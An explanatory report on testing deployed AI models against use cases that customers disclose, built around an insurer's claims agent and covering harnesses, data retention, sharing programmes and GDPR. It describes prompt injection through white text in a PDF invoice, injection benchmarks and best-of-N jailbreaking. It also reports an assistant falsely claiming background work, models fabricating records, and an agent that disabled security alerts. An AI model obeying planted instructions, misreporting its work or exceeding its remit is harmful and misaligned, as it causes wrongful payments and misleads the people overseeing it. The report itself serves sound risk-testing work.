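# Testing deployed AI models on use cases that customers disclose

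## What testing on customer-disclosed use cases is

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, also sell access to their AI models to other organisations, which build the models into their own products and office work. The seller often knows little about how these customers use the models, because contracts limit what it may store and read, and much of the surrounding software runs on the customers' systems. Testing on customer-disclosed use cases partly addresses this problem. The seller asks its business customers to describe or share the tasks they give the model, then turns what they share into repeatable tests of whether the model does harm in those tasks.

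The practice involves three parties. The *provider* develops the model and offers it to others. The *customer* is an organisation that uses the model in its product or work, usually under a commercial contract. An *end user* is a person who interacts with the customer's product or whose data passes through it, and who usually has no contract with the provider.

A *use case* is a specific job the model does for a customer, including its instructions, tools, inputs, users and consequences. "Customer service" is too vague to qualify, but answering delivery questions for a furniture shop, with the power to refund a late order, comes close. A use case becomes a *disclosed use case* when the customer chooses to describe or share it with the provider. A *use-case test* is a repeatable set of tasks and grading rules built from a disclosed use case. Conversations that a provider pulls from its own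 logs under its ordinary terms may be excellent test material, but they don't count as disclosed because no customer chose to share them.

This practice has no settled name, and "testing on customer-disclosed use cases" is only a description. Most of the relevant published evidence comes from related work, such as benchmarks for AI agents or replayed consumer conversations, and applies to this practice only by inference.

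### An insurer as the running example

For example, an insurer might handle travel and accident claims with an *agent*, a model with tools that let it act as well as write. The agent reads incoming claims and their attachments, drafts letters to claimants, and can approve payments of up to 500 euros on its own. The insurer is the customer. The claimants are end users, and so is a doctor whose name and notes appear in a claim file, though she may never learn that a model read them.

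The agent might approve a claim that the policy excludes, or pay the same dental bill twice. The 500-euro limit restricts the size of each wrong payment but not the number of them, so a thousand wrong payments of 400 euros would total 400,000 euros. The agent might also put a medical detail in the wrong letter, which a spending limit can't prevent. For example, it might mention one traveller's psychiatric treatment to the relative who booked the trip.

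A model can also fail because of text hidden in an attachment. For example, someone might add a line to a PDF invoice, in white type on a white background, that tells any AI system processing the file to approve the claim. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

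The agent may also file a false report, noting that it checked the policy or sent the letter when it did neither. Researchers have documented this behaviour in other settings. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT conversation in which the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, left the user waiting for hours, and then admitted that it could not do the work. When OpenAI used AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models, the agents found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. In a claims department, a false report can hide the other failures, because a supervisor who opens the file sees a completed check.

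A tester can look for prompt injection without knowing anything about insurance. But the tester needs the insurer's help to judge whether a payment was wrongful, which depends on the policy wording, or whether a medical detail leaked, which depends on who had a right to it.

### Why one model carries different risks

The insurer's agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, treats the model as the learned component that turns context into language and requests for action, and the harness as the control layer that determines which actions are available and the rules they run under. So the model can only request a payment, and the harness determines whether it goes through. If the payment software rejects anything above 500 euros, the limit holds even if the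 model mistakenly requests more. If the limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, it holds only while the model follows that sentence, and a well-worded invoice could cause the model to ignore it.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the same model's vulnerability to malicious instructions varies between harnesses. Its 128 cases cover payments, refunds and other actions. Each case gives an agent an ordinary task and plants a malicious instruction in something it will read while doing the task, such as an email, a document or a stored note. Each case ran three times in a sealed environment with mock services, and another model graded the transcripts and the changes the agent left behind. With the language model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Results varied by only about 2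 to 3 percentage points between repeated runs.

GLM-5.2 finished between 92.9% and 96.8% of the legitimate tasks in all three harnesses, so a customer who checked only whether the work got done would have noticed nothing wrong. In OpenClaw, the model explicitly pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so in at least 46.9% of runs it pointed out a risk and the attack still succeeded. The ranking of models also changed between harnesses. GLM-5.2 had the lowest attack success rate in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 had the lowest in Hermes and OpenClaw. None of these harnesses is a claims system, so the percentages don't estimate the insurer's own risk. But they make it unlikely that a single safety ranking of a provider's models would hold for every customer.

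The safety of stronger models seems to depend more on the harness, at least in coding work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that weaker models tended to do harm whichever harness they ran in, whereas stronger models might do harm on a task in one harness but not in another. The choice of model still matters a lot. Within a single harness, two models with the same 97.2% pass rate on the benchmark's capability tasks differed by 39.3 percentage points in how often attacks on them succeeded.

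Harnesses vary in how they affect a model's safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared bare models with the scientific research agents that developers build around them. Attacks that mostly failed against some bare models became much more effective once the harness was in place, particularly when the attacker could adapt, but some configurations left harmful compliance unchanged or lowered it. A provider therefore has to know the harness and cannot just subtract a standard deployment penalty from the model's safety score.

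### What the provider can see

To bill a customer, a provider counts the *tokens* the customer uses, which are the word fragments in which models process text. OpenAI's developer documentation lists usage statistics and billing information under "system data", separate from customer content such as prompts and responses. The insurer's provider may know that the account used 40 million tokens on a Tuesday without knowing whether they were claims letters or advertising copy.

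Access to the traffic itself would be of limited help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 *tool calls*, a model's requests to use a tool, from customers who reach Claude through the company's API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model). Anthropic could not reliably join separate requests into one session, so it had to classify each action in isolation. Claude did the classifying, and privacy limits kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The company could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an apparently autonomous agent's work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent, so a field like insurance would be a small part of the sample.

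A provider with the same view of the claims agent would see a request to approve 480 euros, but not whether the money is paid out, whether a clerk reviews the day's approvals at five o'clock, or whether the policy covered the loss. The insurer knows all of this and can tell the provider.

### Retention, zero retention and training

Three contract terms determine how much of the traffic the provider holds and what it may do with that traffic. People often confuse these terms, but each covers a different issue.

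*Default retention* is how long the provider keeps prompts and responses when the customer has no special arrangement. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both, for up to 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer to comply with the law or protect someone from harm. Some features store data until the customer deletes it.

*Zero data retention* is an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing, with stated exceptions. Customers need the provider's approval to get it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic reserves the right to store what it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. For its most capable models, listed in its *Covered Models*, Anthropic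 keeps data for at least 30 days by default, a rule that became contentious with business customers in 2026. Even with zero retention, OpenAI still runs automated safety checks on each interaction as it passes through, keeping the content only until the checks finish.

The *ban on training* restricts how a provider uses data, regardless of how long it stores the data. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in, so an ordinary API customer has both 30-day retention and a training ban. Anthropic also does not train on commercial data by default. Customers can waive the ban. For example, Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites organisations to share their sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for purposes that include training.

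Suppose the insurer has zero data retention as well as the usual ban on training. The provider then has no stored claims from which to build a test, and it learns about the claims agent only if the insurer describes it. The training ban does not obviously cover a test built from customer data, because running a test measures a model without changing it. But a provider that keeps adjusting its next model until it passes the insurer's test has come close to training on that test, so the insurer would do well to settle how the ban applies to tests before it shares anything.

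### Benchmarks, replay and live monitoring

Providers already have other ways to learn how their models behave. One is a *benchmark*, a fixed, shared set of tasks and scoring rules, written in advance, for comparing models. HarnessRisk is an example. OpenAI uses fixed test sets to track known failures from one generation of models to the next. A benchmark could show the insurer whether a model tends to obey planted instructions, but a shared test is unlikely to contain this insurer's policy wording.

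Replay uses *production traffic*, the requests and responses that pass through a model in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, removed the old model's last answer and had a candidate model write a new one. They then counted how often an automated grader found misbehaviour. This estimates how often the new model will misbehave with the kind of people who already use the old one. The method misses behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The study would also have missed the insurer's claims, because the researchers excluded business traffic.

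Live monitoring observes the deployed model, where failures have consequences. While monitoring agents inside its own company, OpenAI found one that had disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, an office chat program, to cover monitoring notifications too. Few test writers would have thought of that. But monitoring misses some problems, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. The insurer can monitor its own agent as closely as it likes, but under zero retention its provider gets little more than an automated signal that a certain type of problem occurred.

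In a use-case test, the provider runs a model in a reconstruction of one customer's job before anyone has to rely on it for the real one. For the insurer, that might mean invented claims, its actual instructions, and a mock payment tool that records what the model tried to approve. The insurer also explains which outcomes it would count as harm and how bad each would be, information that a replayed chat lacks. The test can reflect only what the insurer discloses. If the insurer forgets to mention that a clerk reviews approvals at five o'clock, the provider will misjudge the risk and have no way of finding out.

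## What customers disclose and how it reaches the provider

The insurer could describe its claims agent to the provider in one sentence, hand over a running copy of the whole system, or choose one of several forms of disclosure in between. More detailed disclosures let the provider test things it would otherwise have to guess.

### From a short description to a working copy

A customer might give a short description, such as "We use the model to assess travel claims and write to claimants." The provider could then choose existing tests for prompt injection or medical privacy and make up some claims. But this description omits the payment tool, so the provider would probably test the letters and never learn that the agent can pay the same dental bill twice.

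*System instructions* are the standing text that tells a model how to behave in an application, and *tool definitions* list each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. With both, the provider can build mock tools that accept the same requests as the real ones. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens its own customer-service agents this way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a setup in which a test version of the agent uses the live tool definitions, but any tool that would change something returns an invented response. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls.

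Tests with Nubank's mock tools don't cover the bank's back-end systems or any lasting effects of the agent's actions. For the insurer, a mock payment tool would show the agent requesting a second payment for the dental bill, but not whether the real payment software would reject it or whether that software enforces the 500-euro limit.

Sample inputs show how messy the work is. Real claims might include photographed receipts, letters in two languages, or a doctor's note that contradicts the claim form, whereas a tester who had to invent claims would probably write tidier ones. The provider also needs to know how the customer chose the samples. Google's *Logs and datasets* suggests that customers assemble both representative sets and collections of edge cases from their records. If the insurer sends only claims that once caused trouble, the failure rate on them won't reveal much about how the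 agent handles typical claims. The provider also can't tell from the samples alone which claims the agent should have paid.

A customer's own test set does supply the right answers. OpenAI's *Working with evals* divides evaluation into describing the task, running test inputs and analysing the results. The insurer might have 300 old claims with the decisions its senior staff consider correct, which would let the provider spot a wrongful approval without expertise in travel insurance. But the insurer probably wrote the set to check whether the agent does its job. If the set tests only the payment decision, an agent could pass every item and still mention psychiatric treatment to the wrong relative.

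Full transcripts record what the model received, what it did and what its tools returned, so they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The provider can also replay them with a newer model, but only up to the point where the newer model does something the old one didn't. For example, if the old model looked up an insurance policy but the new one requests the claimant's previous claims, the transcript contains no response to that request and the tester has to make one up.

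Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They had a second model simulate the tools and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

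These results, and the errors in the researchers' separate forecasts for ChatGPT, suggest that a working copy of the application helps a tester a lot. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the frequency of one kind of misbehaviour 21-fold, it seems mostly because the test setup differed from the live one. They estimated that with a perfect replica, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But OpenAI was testing on its own staff's work and used only sessions for which it had the full code. The insurer would have to supply test versions of its policy database, claims history and payment software, and these would still leave out the clerk's five o'clock review of approvals.

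### Sharing programmes and feedback

The standing channels for customer disclosures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly carry transcripts and logged requests. The channels' terms would exclude much of what the insurer could share.

Anthropic's Development Partner Program covers only Claude Code sessions that run through the company's own API. An administrator opts in for the whole organisation, and every member receives notice. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves the programme. Accounts with zero data retention and customers who reach Claude through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex can't join.

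Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company use the data "in connection with Anthropic's products and services, including to train models". That wording seems to allow risk tests, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to building any. But the claims agent isn't Claude Code, so its traffic falls outside the programme. If the insurer's programmers used Claude Code to build the agent, their sessions might reveal its instructions and tool definitions, but probably few claims.

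Individual Claude Code users can also send Anthropic a session with the `/feedback` command, which transmits the full conversation history, including code. Under the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company stored feedback transcripts for 30 days and promised not to train generative models on them. By May 2026, *Data usage* gave a retention period of five years and allowed the company to use feedback to improve its products and services, without repeating that promise. An organisation that approved the command in 2025 and never reread the terms could now be sharing far more than it meant to. The command is off by default for customers on the large cloud platforms.

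Claude Code has a second feedback channel with narrower terms. After a user rates a session, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation and the raw session log. It removes access keys that it recognises but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and is not allowed to train on them.

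OpenAI still offered opt-in sharing of API traffic in September 2026, under the terms in *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. An organisation's owner can turn sharing on for all projects or only some, and can turn it off at any time. Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention can't take part. OpenAI uses the data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform future evaluation and training, so the stated purposes include testing. But it asks customers to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which for the insurer would exclude nearly every claim and perhaps the agent's instructions too.

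OpenAI also let customers share the test sets they built on its Evals platform, and in return processed up to seven runs a week for free. Of these channels, this came closest to use-case testing, because a customer could send the inputs and the grading rules together. The channel appears to have closed. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the platform was to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November, and those dates still appeared in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum on 30 October. The company directs customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool, but the notice includes no new way to share tests with OpenAI.

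Google lets the owner of a Gemini API project turn on logging, select individual requests and responses, and share them as a dataset. It presents this as a way to give feedback on the model's behaviour "for your specific use case". Under Google's *Data Logging and Sharing*, the company may use the dataset for training and evaluation, and human reviewers may read it after Google has disconnected it from the customer's account. Disconnecting the data protects the customer, but a reviewer who notices an odd payment decision then can't easily ask the insurer whether it was correct. Google's logging also doesn't support inputs that contain PDFs, so the dataset would not include the invoice with the hidden instruction.

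### Early access to unreleased models

In early access, the customer keeps its application and the provider gives it access to the model. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four companies that tried Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its public release. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had experienced lawyers try the model and ran its own benchmark of legal work, on which the model scored 90.2%. Lovable and bolt.new, which sell tools for building apps, combined automated tests with hands-on trials. Staff at bolt.new initially kept their impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another.

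This arrangement removes most of the guesswork about the harness, because the customer can use the real one. But the provider learns only what the customer notices and reports. Anthropic's account is partly promotional, and its findings are about quality: bugs fixed, designs improved, and long tasks finished.

One of the compliments describes behavior that would interest a risk tester. An engineer at Shopify, the e-commerce company, was delighted that the model, when asked to move something from one page into a menu, also created many details he hadn't asked for. In the claims department, the same behavior could lead an agent to approve a payment when someone had only asked it to draft a letter. The engineer had no reason to report this as a risk, and a few days of trials may be too short to show how often it happens.

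### Forms that customers must complete

Some customers must describe their use case to get access. These descriptions aren't voluntary, so they don't count as disclosed use cases, and the requirement probably affects what customers write.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that runs Bedrock, requires new customers of Anthropic's models to submit a form. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the customer gives its name, website and industry, states whether the users are inside or outside the company, and describes its use cases in up to 8,192 characters, or roughly 1,300 words. AWS grants access immediately after the customer submits the form, so customers gain nothing by answering carefully. One submission can cover a whole organisation, and customers who connect through one particular endpoint don't need to submit anything. The form is required only once, so an insurer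 that wrote "drafting letters to claimants" wouldn't have to update it if its AI agent later gained the ability to pay claimants.

Customers' answers matter more in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals access to capabilities that the company's safeguards would otherwise block. Applicants describe their security work and attest to their protections, and Anthropic assigns them to one of three access tiers. It may turn down an organisation whose main business isn't defensive, and it is more cautious with those that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It can also narrow or withdraw access later.

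An applicant therefore has good reason to write at length about protecting hospitals and briefly about its police contract. It also has some reason not to lie, because the programme normally requires data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. These are inferences from incentives, which Anthropic could check by comparing applications with later traffic.

Required forms can still yield useful detail. Approved organisations that want to use the model to do security work for their own customers must apply separately for each service and describe how it runs, who operates the model and what the customers receive. With the applicant's consent, the provider could use this description as a starting point for a use-case test.

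### Why customers share or hold back

The companies in Anthropic's account of early access wanted a model that worked well in their products and wanted to be ready on launch day. One Shopify engineer valued the chance to shape the tools his colleagues would use.

Providers have also offered discounts or free usage in exchange for data. In 2025, Anthropic gave members of the Development Partner Program 30% off the price of input to its mid-range Sonnet models in Claude Code, though the current terms don't mention a discount. Since December 2024, OpenAI has given free tokens to qualifying organisations that share traffic. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* lists an allowance of up to one million tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones, with lower limits for customers in the lowest usage tiers. The allowance is the same whether the tokens contain advertising copy or insurance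 claims, so a customer that wants free tokens with as little worry as possible will share its least sensitive project, which adds to the selection bias among volunteers.

Fear of enforcement discourages customers from disclosing how they use a model, perhaps most of all where a test would be most useful. Suppose the insurer's agent rejects some claims without human review, and the insurer isn't sure that the provider's usage policy allows this. The insurer could lose access to the model if it describes this use honestly, and it loses nothing for now by staying silent.

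Customers may also worry about helping their rivals. Instructions and test sets contain a company's know-how, and if a provider trains on them, the improvement reaches everyone who uses the model. Anthropic presents this as a benefit of its programme, which it says improves Claude's coding for all users, but an insurer might not want to help improve claims handling for all insurers. Sometimes the provider is also a competitor. Anthropic arguably competes with Lovable and bolt.new because it sells its own coding tool.

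The provider gains examples of real work, early warning of failures and, with early access, some good publicity. It also has a reason to be reluctant, because once it knows about a dangerous use, it has to decide whether to intervene and can't plead ignorance if something goes wrong.

### What risk testing would need

Most of these channels exist to improve products or train models. Providers could start making them useful for risk testing by asking for consent to testing separately from consent to training. A customer that joins the Development Partner Program or shares its OpenAI traffic currently accepts both. When Claude Code users agree to share a session after rating it, Anthropic already receives the full transcript without the right to train on it, so it could presumably offer similar terms for a claims agent.

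Customers would also have to supply information that transcripts leave out, such as which outcomes count as harm, what the payment software blocks and who checks the agent's work. The insurer could explain this in a few pages and add twenty invented insurance claims. Zero data retention excludes it from the automatic sharing programmes but wouldn't prevent it from supplying this material, although its instructions and policy wording might still be confidential.

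Someone at the provider would then need to be able to ask the insurer questions, and the insurer would have to report changes, such as a new payment limit of 2,000 euros. Both sides would also need to agree in advance on what happens if a test uncovers a breach of the usage policy. If the provider promised to raise the problem privately and allow time for a fix, customers would risk less by being honest, though the provider could hardly make that promise to a customer that was doing serious harm.

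Early access might need the least change, because the customers in it already run their own tests on unreleased models. An insurer with early access could add invoices with hidden instructions to real claims, connect the agent to a mock payment tool, and report how many payments the model wrongly tried to approve. The real claims would stay on the insurer's systems. But the provider would have to trust the insurer's count, and would need the insurer's help again to test the next model.

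## Customer privacy and confidentiality

If the insurer shares 300 old claims for testing, it also shares the medical details of several hundred people, its own rules for spotting fraud, and clues about how to trick its claims agent. These exposures harm different parties, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### What a disclosure can expose

The claims contain *personal data*, which in EU law means any information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of it concerns the claimants, including their names, passport numbers, bank details and diagnoses. But a claim file also mentions people who never dealt with the insurer, such as the doctor who wrote the notes or the friend who was driving the hire car. Leaking details of a traveller's psychiatric treatment from a test set would hurt that traveller as much as leaking them from the claims system.

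The agent's instructions may contain trade secrets, such as a rule to approve dental bills under 200 euros without a receipt, or to check more closely any claim filed within a week of the policy's purchase. A rival could copy these rules, and a fraudster could work around them. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so an insurer that shared its claims manual without a confidentiality agreement might lose legal protection for it.

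Test results also need protection, sometimes more than the material the customer handed over. Suppose the provider finds that adding a certain line of white text to a 480-euro invoice gets it approved nine times out of ten. Anyone who obtains that test case can use it to commit fraud until someone fixes the agent, and it may also work on other insurers' agents that use the same model.

The fact that a company uses AI for a task may itself be confidential. Claimants might object if they learned that a model rejects claims, and a bank that describes using a model to study a particular takeover target reveals a possible takeover. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists *organisational disclosure* among the privacy harms that the company tries to prevent when it gives outside researchers data on how people use Claude. This means linking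 a recognisable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

Deleting names doesn't reliably prevent this. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data, and they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. The insurer's instructions are full of distinctive wording, including the names of its policies.

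The insurer can decide how much to risk its own trade secrets, security and reputation, but it has much less freedom with its claimants' data.

### Why the customer's consent is not enough

An insurer that signs an agreement to share claims data can't consent on behalf of its claimants. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent has to come from the person the data describe, and it has to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The insurer could ask its claimants, but someone waiting for money may not feel free to refuse, and the insurer probably wouldn't think to ask the doctors named in the claims.

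Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so using the data without it can still be lawful. The insurer probably handles most claims data because it needs them to perform its contract with the traveller. A provider that wanted the data for tests might rely on its *legitimate interests*, a ground that applies unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. Using health data is harder to justify, because Article 9 bans it unless one of several exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. An exception for legal claims may cover an insurer deciding whether to pay a hospital bill, but it's hard to see how it would cover a model developer checking its next release.

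The provider's duties also depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf, following its documented instructions. When the claims agent runs, the insurer is the controller and the provider is normally its processor. Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies the company as the processor for customers who use its own API. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company is the processor, so a customer on either platform that shared claims with Anthropic would be disclosing them to a new recipient.

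Testing can change these roles. If the insurer asks the provider to test whether a new model will pay the same dental bill twice, and the provider does only that, it remains a processor. If the provider adds the claims to the tests it runs before every release, it is using them for its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The provider would then need its own legal ground and, unless an exemption applied, would have to tell the claimants what it was doing. Many use-case tests would serve both parties, so they should specify in the contract who decides what.

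The insurer collected the claims to decide them, and testing a model looks like a different purpose. The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, in Article 5, prohibits reuse only when it is incompatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) lists factors to weigh: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

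The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to test data in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet and television company had copied customer records into a test database after a server fault, and a hacker later accessed the database. The court held that using customers' data to run tests and correct errors can be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, because errors can disrupt the service those customers signed up for. But a company can't keep the test data longer than the tests and corrections require.

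By that reasoning, the insurer has a decent argument for testing its claims agent on its own old claims, but the provider has a weaker argument for using them in its general release tests. Those tests have little to do with whether one traveller gets her hospital bill paid, she wouldn't expect the model's developer to have her file, and the data are medical. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, given suitable safeguards. A provider might try to classify its tests as one of these, but a routine check before a product launch seems a poor fit.

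Article 5 also requires *data minimisation*, which means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. If twenty invented claims would reveal the double payment, the insurer would struggle to justify sending 300 real ones. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous information, so both companies have a strong reason to look for test material that no one can trace to a person.

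### The 2026 dispute over data retention

In 2026, a dispute over misuse monitoring showed how strongly some business customers object to a provider holding their data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 2 April, stated that the company had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, a new rule took effect requiring prompts and responses for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days on every platform, even for customers that had zero data retention.

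Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the rule by pointing to attacks that can be detected only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic said that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log would record their access. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

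Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. For regulated companies, this was partly because of the administrative work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes firms that would have had to notify all their own customers that a new company held their data, and then update their contracts. Many also follow strict rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own trained staff to do any reviewing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that these customers did not object to having their data reviewed, but to who would review it.

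The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, objected for a different reason. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. The tests are supposed to measure how a model handles problems it hasn't seen, so they lose their value if the questions leak into training data. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. Even so, it calls these questions "semi-private" because it has to send them to outside companies and some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

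The insurer would have a milder version of the same problem if it ran its own tests through an ordinary account. The provider would briefly hold every test case, including those the insurer was saving to test future models.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for suspicious patterns across related requests. An OpenAI executive gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

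Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. The system keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. The system's public beta began on 23 November.

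As of December 2026, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is still in beta. Customers can use it through Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft's will follow. The 30-day retention rule still covers Anthropic's strongest models, including the newest, Fable 5.2. Customers who aren't eligible for the new system or the temporary exception have to let Anthropic or their cloud provider retain their data, or choose another model. Anthropic didn't extend the rule to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

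OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing in its developer documentation as an option for approved customers that set up their own storage. It has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. OpenAI calls one of the resulting arrangements *Safety Retention* and limits it to investigating or preventing severe risks. Under this arrangement, OpenAI staff may read content that the company's classifiers flag.

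### What these systems let the provider see

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns the category and severity of a suspected problem but receives none of the content. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets a more detailed alert, can look up the conversation in its own records, and can share it with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divides the information in a similar way. Anthropic's software periodically runs 15-minute scans of the traffic in the customer's storage, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If it finds a potential threat, Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the data behind it. The customer gets a *Safety Case*, a report that contains no prompts or responses, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity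 without retaining your data* (2026) explains. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs these checks, and the data stay in its environment.

Both companies promise that their employees won't see the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out in early September that the companies' software still has to unlock and read it. At that time, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper. Metz reported that OpenAI is also testing *private inference*, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them.

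OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems to detect misuse, and neither system would give them material for use-case tests. Anthropic's is designed to detect attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen login details, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database. An agent that pays a dental bill twice probably wouldn't trigger an alert, because each payment is an ordinary use of a permitted tool. Even if it did, Anthropic wouldn't receive the bill, the policy wording or the payment request, so it couldn't reconstruct the failure. At most, the provider could learn from an alert which customer to call.

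### Five ways to test with less exposure

With redaction, the insurer removes identifying details from real claims before it shares them. OpenAI released a model for this job, which the insurer could download and run on its own computers (*OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*). The filter looks for eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, and found about 98% of them on one benchmark (EgoistAI, *OpenAI's Privacy Filter*). If that rate held for insurance files, and each of 300 claims contained 50 identifying details, the filter would miss about 290 of the 15,000.

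The filter also has no category for diagnoses or unusual events. Even without his name, a claim from a choirmaster who broke his pelvis in an avalanche may identify him to anyone who reads the local paper. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, which Anthropic uses to judge its own data releases, data is anonymous only if no one can single out a person, match the data to information held elsewhere about that person, or infer anything specific about them. Many redacted claims would fail at least one of these conditions, so the GDPR would still apply to them.

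Redaction preserves the contradictions and strange phrasing of real claims, but it can remove facts that the test depends on. Without dates, a tester can't tell whether the treatment began before the policy did. Without invoice numbers, two copies of one dental bill may look like two separate bills. The insurer can avoid some of this damage by shifting every date in a file by the same number of days and replacing each name or number with the same fake one wherever it appears.

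Synthetic rewriting replaces the whole claim with a new one that poses the same problem. The traveller, country and injury change, but the claimant still submits the same bill twice, a week apart. If the rewriter does this well, the file no longer describes a real person, and the provider could keep the test for years. The rewriter has to read the original, so this step should take place on the insurer's side, and someone should check that no identifying detail has survived. The main drawback is that a rewritten claim contains only the difficulties that the rewriter noticed. If the agent failed because one page of the scan was upside down and the rewriter typed everything out neatly, the agent will pass the test and keep failing on real claims.

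An insurer that shares only a description of its use case fully protects its claimants' privacy, as long as the description contains no real examples. The description still reveals how the insurer uses AI, and perhaps some trade secrets. The tests are also less realistic, because the AI provider has to invent claims or use public material that seems similar.

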